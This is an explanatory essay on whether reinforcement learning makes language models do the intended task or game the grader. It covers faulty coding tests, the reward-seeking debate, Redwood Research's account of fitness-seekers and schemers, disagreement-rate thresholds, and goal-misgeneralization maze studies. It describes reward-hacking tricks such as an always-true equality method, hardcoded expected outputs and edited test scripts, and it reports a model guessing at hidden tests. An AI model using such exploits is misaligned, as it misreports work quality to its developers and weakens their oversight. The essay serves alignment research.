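# Whether training teaches an AI to complete the intended task or to satisfy the grader, and how many wrong grades separate the two

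## Graders, intended tasks and the ways they can disagree

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its attempts at a task. An algorithm then adjusts the system to make whatever produced high scores more likely. This doesn't require showing the system a correct solution. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, rely on the method for work whose results a computer can check, especially mathematics and programming.

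The score comes from a grader, which may be a set of automatic tests, a program that compares an answer with an answer key, another language model acting as judge, or a person. The designers mean the grader to detect whether the system did the intended task, but sometimes it fails to. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block over instead of stacking it. In another case, a person did the grading, and a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that the hand seemed to be grasping it.

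Such failures are easy to notice, because in almost every attempt the score doesn't match how well the system did the task. The problem is harder when the grader is nearly always right. A system that has learned to do the task and one that has learned to satisfy the grader then get almost the same scores, so researchers cannot tell from the scores which one the training has produced.

### How a score changes a model

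*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the basic method to sampling a number of attempts, evaluating each one, and updating the model to raise the evaluation. The policy is the rule that gives a probability to each possible next action in the current situation. For a language model, the actions are pieces of text and the model is the policy. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, which for a coding agent can include dozens of commands and edits. The reward is the number that the grader returns for the episode, often just 1 or 0. The curriculum is the mixture of environments (tasks together with their surroundings and graders) from which training draws its episodes, and it usually changes during training.

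A reward on its own carries little information, since a 1 means something different on a task that every attempt solves than on one that hardly any attempt solves. Many algorithms therefore work with the advantage, the score of an attempt relative to the average attempt. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, set out in their survey of faulty graders, the policy makes a group of G attempts at the same task. The core of the advantage of attempt *i* is

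A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G).

GRPO in its original form also divides this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but a later variant does not. Without the division, if two of eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The update then makes the text of the passing attempts more probable and the text of the failing ones less probable, regardless of why an attempt passed. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

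### A coding task with hidden tests

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub. Each task consists of a snapshot of a software project, an issue (a written report of a bug or a request), and the tests from the code change that resolved the issue. The agent sees the project and the issue but never the tests. Its patch earns a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

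One of these tasks concerns moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. According to the issue, moto raises no error when a user removes a permission that does not exist, whereas the real service raises ResourceNotFoundException. Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to the issue giving the exact wording of the error message. Suppose the tests now pass exactly those programs that do what the issue describes.

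Suppose two models attempt the task. The first has the goal of intended task completion, which means doing what the environment's designers wanted, whether or not the grader detects it. It writes code that raises the right error with the right message because that is the task. The second has the goal of grader satisfaction, which means doing whatever the grader will score highly, even if the designers didn't want it. It cannot see the tests, so it works out what they probably check and writes the same code, because nothing else will pass. Both models get the same reward and the same advantage. The update strengthens whatever reasoning led each model to the program, and another thousand sound tasks would do the same.

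Real tests are often unsound because of how tasks are usually screened. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a collection typically accepts a task once the original code fails the tests and the reference fix, which the project adopted, passes them. This check shows that it is possible to earn the reward, but not that every correct program will earn it or that incorrect programs won't.

### Four kinds of mistaken grade

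A mistaken grade is one that differs from the grade the designers would have given. It is a false positive if wrong work earns the reward and a false negative if correct work does not. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, and this distinction matters more for the two goals. An error is random if, once we know whether the answer was right, nothing else about the question or the answer helps to predict it. A systematic error depends on some property of the question and the answer, such as a format or a keyword, and a model can learn to cause or avoid it.

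**A random flip.** A minimal grader in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs the tests and returns 0 if they have not finished within three seconds. If the machine happens to be busy, a correct fix to moto can run out of time and earn nothing. (A program that is slow by its own fault will time out again and again, and that is a systematic matter.) Gupta and Joshi give the arithmetic for errors of this sort. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that a wrong program earns a reward and ρ⁻ the chance that a correct one does not. Correct programs then earn 1 − ρ⁻ on average and wrong ones ρ⁺, and the gap between them is

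J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

With ρ⁺ at 0.1 and ρ⁻ at 0.2, a correct program earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. This gap is smaller than it was, but a model that cares only about the grade still does best by writing the correct program. With random flips, the correct program remains the best choice for both goals as long as J stays above zero.

A false positive affects training only if the policy produces an attempt that triggers it. For example, a debugging line left in moto's test file might make the tests pass whenever a program contains a variable with one particular name, forty random characters long. The fault would be systematic, but no attempt would ever contain the name, so no episode would earn a reward through it and the update would have nothing to strengthen. Egashira and colleagues found a real case in their arithmetic experiments, where they altered an answer checker to accept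 any response containing the word "python". One of their models never wrote the word during training and learned about as it would have from a faultless checker. Other models did write it, and learned to exploit it. Whether a false positive is within reach therefore depends on the policy, and can change. Krakovna and colleagues had already warned that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution where a poorer one finds none.

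**A model can learn to trigger some false positives.** Coding agents can do this in several ways. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, the agent works in a folder that also contains test cases and the script that runs them. It can write the expected outputs into its program, have the program read them from the folder, or edit the script. Hidden tests rule out some of these cheats, but not all. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on how researchers use that phrase, mentions a trick that works without seeing the tests. The program returns an object whose equality method always returns true, so any comparison with the expected result succeeds.

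How strongly such a flaw affects training depends on how hard the task is to do honestly. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one task, four honest and four using the equality trick, which always passes. If only one honest attempt passes, the mean reward is 0.625. Each trick attempt then has an advantage of +0.375 and the honest attempts average −0.375, so training moves the model towards the trick. If all four honest attempts pass, all eight advantages are zero and the flaw has no effect. An exploit earns more reward on average than honest work only where honest attempts fail at least some of the time.

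Many false positives involve no trick. Zhang and colleagues show a patch to the data analysis library pandas that passes every original test although it ignores an option called `into`. A model could have written it by oversight, whether its goal was to complete the intended task or to satisfy the grader. The tests will accept the same patch every time, and Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, stresses that such an error, unlike a random flip, never averages out. But it becomes an exploit only when a model learns to leave out what the tests do not cover, and Zhang saw no sign of that in his own training runs.

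**A systematic false negative can reward guessing what the tests require.** The original moto issue left out the sentence about the error message, yet the tests demanded that exact message. The model passed in none of eight attempts before the repair and in seven afterwards. When all eight attempts fail, each has an advantage of zero, so the flaw only wasted the attempts in that group. The effect is different when some attempts guess the required wording. Another task, from pandas, was to deprecate a kind of input, that is, to warn users that support for it will end. The issue gave no text for the warning, but the tests required the project's own sentence word for word. In one group of eight attempts, all eight added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four others failed on the wording alone. The passing attempts had an advantage of +0.75, and those four, whose warnings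 may have been just as good, had −0.25.

Here the rewarded program does the intended task and also something that only the grader required. A model that aims at the grade has reason to look for such extras. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a suggestive case from an evaluation rather than training. The tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes that a parameter of that name had appeared around that version, and wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The case is ambiguous, because a model trying to give the project's maintainers what they wanted might also have added the parameter.

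### The disagreement rate

Random flips and unreachable false positives leave the two models with the same best course of action. The goals separate on false positives that the model can learn to trigger and on false negatives that it can learn to get around by guessing. The disagreement rate, q, measures how much of the training consists of such cases: it is the share of training episodes in which satisfying the grader predictably earns more than completing the intended task. To make "earns more" exact, let T(e) be the average reward that the model would collect in environment *e* if it worked at the intended task, failures included, and let G(e) be the average if it worked at the grade. Then

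q = Pr[G(e) > T(e)]

for an environment that the curriculum supplies at random. Where the tests are sound, G(e) and T(e) are equal.

The quantity q differs from the share of wrong grades. A grader that flips a fifth of its verdicts at random has a q of zero, while a loophole that the model could use but has not yet tried counts towards q even though it has produced no wrong grades. q also changes during training. It falls when the model gets better at the intended task, because T(e) rises towards G(e), and it rises when a more capable model finds loopholes that it could not reach before. One training run by Zhang and colleagues had 80 updates, each on 16 tasks with eight attempts per task, for a total of 10,240 episodes, so a q of 1% would mean about a hundred episodes.

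Counting q also requires agreement on what the designers intended, and people sometimes disagree. In one of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues had two AI systems audit, the issue described a function that mishandled arrays with no dimensions, and the tests also covered a plain integer. One auditor held that integers went beyond the issue. The other held that the issue gave the root cause, with an integer as its example, so a fix that left integers broken had not resolved it. The test adds to q only on the first reading.

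The question about the two goals has two parts. The first is which goal a model learns when q is zero or tiny. The grades then favour neither goal, or barely favour one, so something else must determine which the model learns. The second is how large q must become before the learned behaviour changes, and whether it changes gradually or all at once.

A model's behaviour on the wrongly graded episodes is separate from the goal it carries into new situations. If a model uses the equality trick on all the hundred or so episodes where the grader rewards it, it may have picked up a narrow habit that belongs to one style of programming task. Or it may have become a reward-seeker, a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. We would then expect it to look for the equivalent of the trick when writing an essay or advising a patient. Its record on the hundred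 episodes fits both explanations, so telling them apart requires testing the model in a new situation where the habit and the goal call for different actions.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a faulty training reward from cheating on a task that somebody sets in plain words. A model can do the first without any notion of a grader, as when training on human approval makes it flatter people. The essay argues that the two nearly coincide only in a reward-seeker. It also argues that cheating on a task can emerge from training in which every outcome label was correct, so a model may cheat after training even if q was zero.

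## The argument that wrong grades teach an agent to seek the grade

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued against the common expectation that if reinforcement learning produces a very capable system, that system will want reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions led to it. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot is processing the trash and the bin at those moments, so the presses strengthen its habits of noticing trash and picking it up. They don't strengthen a habit of thinking about the button, because the robot has not been thinking about it.

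The robot's trainer presses the button only when the trash is in the bin. Several researchers argued in the comments under the essay about what happens when the reward is less reliable.

### The exchange of 2022

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training on human feedback, disagreed with Turner. He wrote that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to work better than trying to complete the task, and the training algorithm should come to favour that approach. Turner had relied partly on exploration, since an agent that never tries the reward button is never reinforced for pressing it. Christiano thought exploration mostly didn't matter, because reward and task completion differ slightly even in ordinary attempts. For an agent to learn "task completion" instead of "reward", the two would have to match perfectly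 in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

"Perfectly" is slightly too strong, since randomly flipped grades favour neither goal. Christiano's argument requires a disagreement rate q above zero, and he would surely say that almost every real curriculum has one.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like learning algorithms, replied with an argument about the start of training. In the first few episodes, the agent gets reward when it completes the task, so it might come to want task completion, reward, or both to different degrees. Byrnes thought it hard to predict which. If the agent wants task completion, and is by then clever enough to understand its situation, it may avoid situations where reward doesn't match task completion. He compared this to his own avoidance of highly addictive drugs, which he knows would change what he wants even though he hasn't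 tried them.

Another commenter thought this plausible if the only disagreements were rare and spectacular, such as the AI seizing control of its own reward, but less plausible if the agent could almost always do slightly better by working out what its human graders would like. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but added that they might not be. Training algorithms often include regularization, which pushes the network towards simpler or smaller settings and could favour a policy that earns slightly less reward.

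Turner's own example of avoidance is an agent that has learned to seek raspberries and faces a maze containing a blueberry worth a hundred times as much reward. The agent foresees that eating the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker, so it stays out of the maze. One critic objected that an agent able to foresee the training update could also foresee the reward, and that existing planning agents would go and get the blueberry. Others in the thread traced the dispute to what the update acts on. If it raises or lowers whole policies, an agent protects its raspberry-seeking by collecting as much reward as it can, including from blueberries, but if it strengthens whichever motive produced the action, collecting blueberries strengthens a motive other than raspberry-seeking.

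A language model in training is less able to avoid things than the raspberry agent, because its developers choose the tasks. It can still decline to use a loophole it has detected, so that the update has no exploit to reinforce, but it has to decline almost every time. If a model used a loophole in one attempt out of a thousand, a run of 10,240 episodes like the one by Zhang and colleagues would contain about ten uses, and each use that scored above its group's average would make the next one more likely.

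### The argument in steps

Christiano's comment is short. Spelled out for a model that trains on many kinds of task, the argument runs as follows.

1. The environments change during training. A model that repairs software in one batch may solve mazes or write sonnets in the next, and the graders work differently too.
2. In every environment, the update strengthens whatever led to a higher score than the average attempt.
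3. A way of thinking that is active in many environments therefore collects reinforcement from all of them, while a skill that serves one kind of task collects it only there.
4. Two ways of thinking are active everywhere: working out what the designers want, and working out what the grader will score highly. Where the grades are sound, both lead to the same action and gain equally.
5. In a share q of the episodes, working out what the grader will score highly earns more.
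6. No episodes favour task completion to the same degree, so the small advantage accumulates until grader satisfaction directs the model's behaviour everywhere.

The argument is about invariants, features of rewarded behaviour that stay the same while the environments change. It is a reply to Turner, who had asked his critics why an early agent should think "if I put the trash away, I will get reward" any more than "if I put the trash away, the wall will be blue". An agent trained in a single blue room may have no reason to, but over a long curriculum the walls change colour while the agent continues to receive a score.

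Turner accepted something close to the third step. He wrote that a broad curriculum might strengthen thinking about reward through many tasks at once, while strengthening each task-specific habit only in its own narrow context. He added, fairly, that such training selects equally hard for agents that just do the rewarded activities. A modern language model can represent "what the person who set this task wants" as a single idea that applies to solving mazes and writing sonnets alike. People who find the argument obvious tend to skip Turner's second point and treat such tasks as separate goals, with reward as the only general one. Breadth alone gives grader satisfaction no advantage, so the argument has to rest on the last two steps.

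### What exactly the training favours

Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), made the best-known case that broad training teaches a model to seek the grade. She considered a single powerful model that learns many difficult tasks at once from human feedback, including software development, novel-writing and games. In a discussion with Turner, she said her claim was about behaviour, and that a strategy of figuring out how to get the most reward would beat a strategy such as always doing the nice thing. She called the reward-maximising strategy "playing the training game", and was agnostic about whether a model that plays it values reward for its own sake or some complicated mixture of things.

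Her claim is easier to defend than the sixth step above, because it is about what the model does while a grader is scoring it. Many kinds of model would exploit a mistaken grade if doing so raised their score, but they could behave very differently once the scoring stops.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated some of these kinds. If training rewards an AI for collecting gold coins, a model that comes to want gold coins is, in his terms, a "training saint", because it pursues the goal that the training rewards. A model that wants some part of the reward process itself, such as a high number in the record, is a reward-on-the-episode seeker. He also allows for a model that wants gold things in general, which could happen if coins were the only gold things it met in training. Developers can expose that model by making gold cupcakes easier to get than coins, since it will go for the cupcakes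 and lose reward. The same test would not expose a reward-seeker, because it goes for whatever the process rewards.

Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether training produces reward-seekers, but he finds the hypothesis natural to take seriously because developers can easily detect and penalize goals that easily diverge from reward, such as curiosity. This argument is much weaker against the goal of completing the intended task, which sound environments never penalize.

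He also considers what happens when the reward process changes. A model that learned to satisfy the 2023 process would lose reward in 2024 wherever the new process differed, and training would correct it. Training would not remove a general aim of satisfying whatever process is currently in use, so he expects reward-seekers, if they arise, to have that aim.

The training saint is not quite the same as a model that aims at intended task completion. The two coincide for gold coins, but they can differ when a grade is wrong. The tests for the pandas patch, for example, accepted code that ignored the option `into`. A training saint could leave the option out if "the thing that the process rewards" means code that passes those tests, but would include it if the phrase means a correct patch. Carlsmith acknowledges that the concept is not clean and that the answer depends on where one draws the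 boundary of the reward process.

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the safety research organisation Redwood Research, put forward a more general account called the behavioral selection model. It treats training as a selection process among cognitive patterns, the bits of reasoning and motivation that produce a model's actions. For each pattern one draws a causal graph of what its actions lead to: a passing test, a high reward, reinforcement, and finally influence over how the AI behaves once people are using it. The patterns most likely to survive are those whose actions during training do most to bring about their own survival. In the follow-up Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen sorts the fittest motivations into three families:

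- Fitness-seekers want to survive the selection, or want something just before it in the causal chain, such as reward. The reward-seeker is one kind.
- Schemers want something that surviving would make possible later, such as long-term power, and seek reward as a means to it.
- Patchworks (his word is "kludges") combine many narrower drives that together happen to produce the best-scoring behaviour, for example a drive to hardcode the answers to faulty test cases.

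All three behave almost identically in training, so which one emerges depends on other properties, called implicit priors in the model. According to Redwood Research, fitness-seekers and schemers might have an advantage because they are simple in one respect: each has a single goal that applies in every context. Schemers must also reason that reward is only a means to their goal, and this reasoning may fade because training never requires them to act on the difference.

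In this scheme, intended task completion is among the fittest motivations when q is zero. When q is above zero, it is slightly less fit than the fittest, unless it gains some exceptions and becomes part of a patchwork. Mallen does not think that fitness-seekers are certain to arise, partly because of inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed or even wanted. A model that just follows instructions will then exploit the grader too, and will get as much reward as a reward-seeker. The instruction changes what counts as the intended task, so q falls even though the tests are as faulty as before.

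### How small a disagreement rate could be enough

None of these works gives a number for q. The calculation below uses invented values to show which quantities the answer depends on.

Suppose each attempt by a model has one of two motives, grader satisfaction with probability p or task completion with probability 1 − p. Let g be the reward gap, the average of G(e) − T(e) on the disagreeing episodes. If grader satisfaction always passes those episodes and task completion never does, g is 1. Let T, without brackets, be the amount of training, which is the step size times the number of updates. Let L be the log-odds against grader satisfaction before training, the natural logarithm of (1 − p)/p. If the odds of grader satisfaction start at 1 to 1,000, L is about 6.9. The switch happens when the two motives are equally likely.

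One simple assumption is that the log-odds grow in proportion to the advantage of grader satisfaction over task completion. Averaged over all episodes this advantage is qg, so the whole of training shifts the log-odds by qgT. The switch then requires

q > L / (Tg).

When T is 100,000 and g is 1, the threshold is about 0.007%, or seven disagreeing episodes per 100,000. If real training worked like this, no plausible amount of fixing the tests would prevent the switch.

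But this assumption lets a rare motive grow as fast as a common one. Under a plain softmax policy gradient, the textbook method in which the update works only from the attempts that the model actually makes, a motive behind one attempt in a thousand rarely gets reinforced at all. If a single parameter sets the log-odds, they grow at the rate p(1 − p)qg. At the start that is about a thousandth of the rate in the previous calculation. Adding up the growth from the starting odds to even odds gives

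q > (2L + e^L − e^(−L)) / (Tg).

With the same numbers, the threshold is now about 1%, nearly 150 times as high. (The original GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes rare successes count for more. With very large groups of attempts, its threshold would be between the two, at roughly 0.06%.) The starting odds matter far more in this version, as the following table shows for T = 100,000 and g = 1.

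| Starting odds of grader satisfaction | Threshold for q if growth is proportional to advantage | Threshold for q under plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.002% | 0.015% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.007% | 1% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.014% | out of reach, even if every episode disagreed |

The change would also look abrupt. If the odds that the model aims to satisfy the grader start at 1 to 1,000, plain policy gradient needs almost nine-tenths of the training required for the switch to raise them to 1 to 100. A developer who tested the model at that point would find it aiming to satisfy the grader in only about one attempt in a hundred.

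The amount of training, T, is the least certain number in the calculation. The run by Zhang and colleagues had 80 updates. With a step size of 1, T would be 80, and the proportional rule would require a q of almost 9%, while under plain policy gradient no q would be high enough. Frontier developers train for much longer, but nobody outside those companies can say what their T would be, because the step size here is how far one update moves a motive, which nobody sets directly. q and g also change during training, because both fall on tasks that the model learns to do honestly.

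Thinking about the grader may also have a price. It uses up part of a limited reasoning budget, and on the sound tasks, where it gains nothing, it can distract from the work. If the price is an amount of reward c in every episode, the average advantage of grader satisfaction becomes qg − c. This is positive only if

q > c/g,

and that holds however long training lasts. If c is one hundredth of a full reward and g is 1, the two goals don't switch below a q of 1%, even after a billion updates. The sixth step of the argument, in which a small advantage accumulates until it wins, fails in this case because there is no net advantage to accumulate. In some tasks c might be negative, since it can be easier to guess what a test checks than to understand what a vague request is asking for. Grader satisfaction would then gain ground even with faultless tests.

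### Doing the task, with exceptions

Turner gives an example of the case where q is zero and neither goal takes more effort to pursue. An agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Which of these the agent learns may depend on which concepts the model already uses when training begins, or on which idea is simpler for the network to represent.

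Turner's "exactly when" is the condition that Christiano found so unrealistic, and it fails once q is above zero. Even then, grader satisfaction need not take over, because a model can also learn to do the task except where something else is rewarded. The calculation above excluded this possibility by assuming that a single number governs the model's motives in every episode. If the episodes where the grade and the task disagree have their own number, training changes only that number. The model may then exploit every faulty test it meets while the rest of its behaviour stays the same.

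On the accounting of costs, the model with exceptions can even come out ahead. A model that thinks about the grader everywhere gains qg − c per episode over plain task completion. A model that does so only in the disagreeing episodes pays the price only there, but has to recognise them, at some cost r per episode, and gains q(g − c) − r. It does better whenever

r < (1 − q)c.

If q is 1%, g is 1 and c is 0.005, thinking about the grader in every episode gains 0.005 per episode. Making exceptions gains almost twice as much if recognizing them takes no effort.

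Recognition is very easy when the faulty episodes carry an obvious mark, such as a test script in the working folder. It gets hard when the loopholes look nothing alike and new ones keep appearing, because the only way to spot an unfamiliar loophole may be to examine how the grader works in every episode. At that point r is about as large as c, and the model might as well be a reward-seeker. The invariance argument is therefore strongest for curricula with many different and changing flaws, and weak for a curriculum with one repeated flaw, even if both have the same q.

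Mallen suspects that models which have only learned exploits by rote are less dangerous than fitness-seekers, because they have less ambition and their exploits depend on familiar circumstances. He proposes an experiment, which he calls an honest test, that might tell the two apart. Developers truthfully offer the model full control over its own weights and training process in an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker should take the offer, whereas a model with a habit of hardcoding test answers has no particular reason to. The test works only if the model believes the developers, and training a model on such tests may teach it not to believe them.

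By 2025 language models were exploiting graders often enough that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. He replied in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. By his definition, a reward optimizer must reliably choose reward without task completion over task completion without reward, so a high score or a record of cheating is not enough to show that a model is one. A model that special-cases a test may just be repeating something that earned reward before, which is what his account of reinforcement predicts. He did change his mind on one point. Language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so by his own reasoning training can strengthen thoughts about it, and he thinks it would be easy to make a model prioritize reward on purpose. He therefore concedes that a language model is more likely to become a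 reward optimizer than the trash robot, which had never thought about its button, but he still predicts that ordinary training will not turn a model into one spontaneously.

A different objection, from Oliver Habryka of the discussion site LessWrong, is that the behavioral selection model leaves out what an AI concludes when it reflects on its own motives. Mallen accepts this and says reflection might turn out to be the main cause of AI motivations. Culture and argument, as well as natural selection, have done much to shape people's values, and something similar could happen among AI systems that keep memories or share notes. Mallen doubts that fitness-seeking would survive such a process. A model that wants reward on the current task has little reason to preserve that desire for the future, so any long-term goals it also has may win out, and "reward" is awkward to apply to situations far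 from any training run. The same doubt applies to task completion, since a model that thinks hard about what its designers wanted may form its own view of whether they should get it.

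## Maze and coin games: learning the wrong goal when the deciding levels are rare

The thresholds in the calculation above rest on invented numbers. Researchers have measured real thresholds in small video games, where they build every level and vary how often the agent meets one in which two goals call for different behaviour. Those levels can teach the agent which goal the reward follows. The reward is always correct, so these games have no equivalent of a mistaken grade.

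### A coin that hardly ever moves

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, an agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its reward by touching a coin. The coin is normally at the far right, so going for the coin and going to the end of the level earn the same reward. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels and tested it on levels where the coin was in a random place within reach. The agent still got past the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. Researchers now use the term goal misgeneralization for cases like this, where an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one the reward was based on.

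A success rate alone can hide the failure, because an agent running right will bump into many coins. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline that chose at random between the two or three ways of running and jumping right got it in 55.50%.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures in which the coin's position was random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the levels, and counted how often each agent reached the end of a test level without the coin. These misses became rarer as the share rose. Most of the drop came from the first 2%, which cut the misses to about a third, by one reader's estimate from the published chart. But the agents also died or got stuck more often, so other failures may only have replaced some of the misses.

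The deciding levels don't have to cover every case the agent will meet later. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spread the training coins evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level. The trained agent went for the coin wherever it lay, even far from where coins had appeared in training.

A later version of the coin study by Koch and colleagues gives a reason not to take the phrase "the agent's goal" too literally. Their agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward remained. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then built an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through in all 114 trials in which it reached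 the wall. The actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "get to the wall", and neither had learned "get the coin".

### When a near-perfect score allows the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) states the problem in a general form and proves two theorems about it. In the paper, the true goal is the one that the reward follows, and the proxy goal is the one that an agent might learn instead. A level is one particular environment, such as one maze with the cheese in one place. A policy's score on a level is the reward it collects there on average, with later rewards counting for less.

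Their definitions compare the policies that are best at each goal:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best at the proxy goal is also best at the true goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best at the proxy goal scores more than C below the best possible score for the true goal.

Suppose a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner of the maze. A level is non-distinguishing if the cheese is in the corner or on the only route to it, because a mouse that heads for the corner still gets the reward. The level is distinguishing if the cheese is at the far end of another passage, where that mouse would miss it.

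The share of deciding levels in training is α, and the share after training is β. The dangerous case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one, because the agent then rarely meets a deciding level until people rely on it.

Training never finds exactly the best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this by supposing that it finds some policy whose average score is within a small amount ε, the slack, of the best. Scores run from 0 to 1. Their first theorem is then:

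If α ≤ ε, some policy scores within ε of the best in training but, after training, is perfect at the proxy goal and falls more than βC short of the best score for the true goal.

The proof adds up the score lost by a policy that always pursues the proxy goal and, wherever there is a choice, does so in the way that loses more. By definition, this policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels. On a distinguishing level it can lose at most 1, because scores span a range of 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε. After training, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

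If the cheese is outside the corner in ten of a thousand mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1% of the possible reward. Training that tolerates a 1% shortfall in reward may leave this behavior unchanged.

The theorem shows only that this can happen. A mouse that looks for the cheese meets the same standard, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately do not address which policy a given network would learn first. An α above ε does not guarantee that the mouse learns the true goal either. The mouse may lose much less than a full point on each deciding level by running to the corner, or it may look for the cheese in most mazes and run to the corner in a few. With a larger α, the mistake lowers the average score more, which makes it harder to overlook.

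### Training on the worst case

The average is forgiving because rare levels hardly count in it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore consider a different objective, one that uses regret, the shortfall from the best achievable score:

regret of a policy on a level = best possible score on that level − the policy's score on it.

Minimax-regret training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. It does this by training against an adversary that picks the mixture of levels on which the current policy's regret is largest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse changes its behaviour, even though such mazes were originally rare.

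Their second theorem makes this exact. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum possible, then after training it scores within ε of the best possible on the true goal, whatever α and β are. In the basic version of the problem, the policy can see which level it is on, so a single policy could in principle do the best thing on every level, and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the one it meets after training.

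An adversary that looked for the levels with the lowest scores, rather than the highest regret, could fill the training with mazes that have no route to the cheese. Every policy scores zero in those mazes, so the agent would learn nothing from them. Their regret is also zero, so an adversary that looks for high regret avoids them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that maximising the worst score can allow the wrong goal when even the best possible score on some levels is low.

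The guarantee covers only the levels the adversary can choose from. When the agent cannot see everything about its level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the bound weakens by that amount. It also weakens in proportion to how far the adversary's mixture falls short of the worst one.

### The thresholds in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games to see what happens with real training methods. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese usually lies in the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish usually share a square, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. Keys and Chests follows an earlier experiment by Koch and colleagues. The agent collects keys to open chests and gets a reward only when it opens one. The usual levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. The deciding levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that has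 learned to value keys for themselves will waste time collecting them.

They varied α from one level in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested every agent on deciding levels only. The ordinary method, domain randomization, draws fresh levels from the fixed mixture for each update. They compared it with two methods that imitate the adversary.

One of these, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a store of the levels with the highest regret. It alternates between estimating the agent's regret on new levels and training the agent on stored ones. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels and checks the regret on the results. In the main experiments, these changes could never turn an ordinary level into a deciding one.

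Both methods need the best possible score on a level, which nobody knows in most real tasks. The researchers tried a practical estimate, the highest score the agent had achieved on that level. For comparison, they also calculated the best score exactly, which is possible in a small maze.

| Game | Ordinary training learns the true goal from | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | α of about 10% | every version succeeds at 1%, some below that |
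| Cheese on a Dish | α of about 1% | succeeds at some shares where ordinary training fails |
| Keys and Chests | α of about 10% | ACCEL succeeds at every positive α tested with exact regret, but does worse than ordinary training with estimated regret |

When ordinary training failed, the agents did well on the usual levels, but on the deciding levels they used the same navigation skills to reach the proxy goal. In Cheese in the Corner, this still happened when the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of levels. In the coin game, moving the coin in only about 2% of levels was enough to prevent it, so there is no general threshold for α even among simple games.

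The regret-based methods worked by making the deciding levels less rare in training. In most cases the adversary picked these levels far more often than their share of the underlying mixture, so the agent had to learn which goal earned reward in them. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three games even with one deciding level in 100,000.

Their failures had two causes. The first was that an adversary can only repeat levels it has already found. As α fell, deciding levels reached the store less often, and with each of the weaker methods, the agents learned the wrong goal once α dropped below some threshold. When α was zero, there were no deciding levels to find. ACCEL could still succeed, but only when the researchers allowed changes that created deciding levels.

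The other cause, poor estimates of regret, appeared in Keys and Chests. An agent rarely gets a high score by chance on a level with only three chests. If it has never done so, the highest score on record is low, so the estimated regret is also low and the adversary passes over the levels the agent needs. ACCEL's extra freedom to change levels made this worse, because it followed the bad estimates further.

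### When the reward backs the other goal

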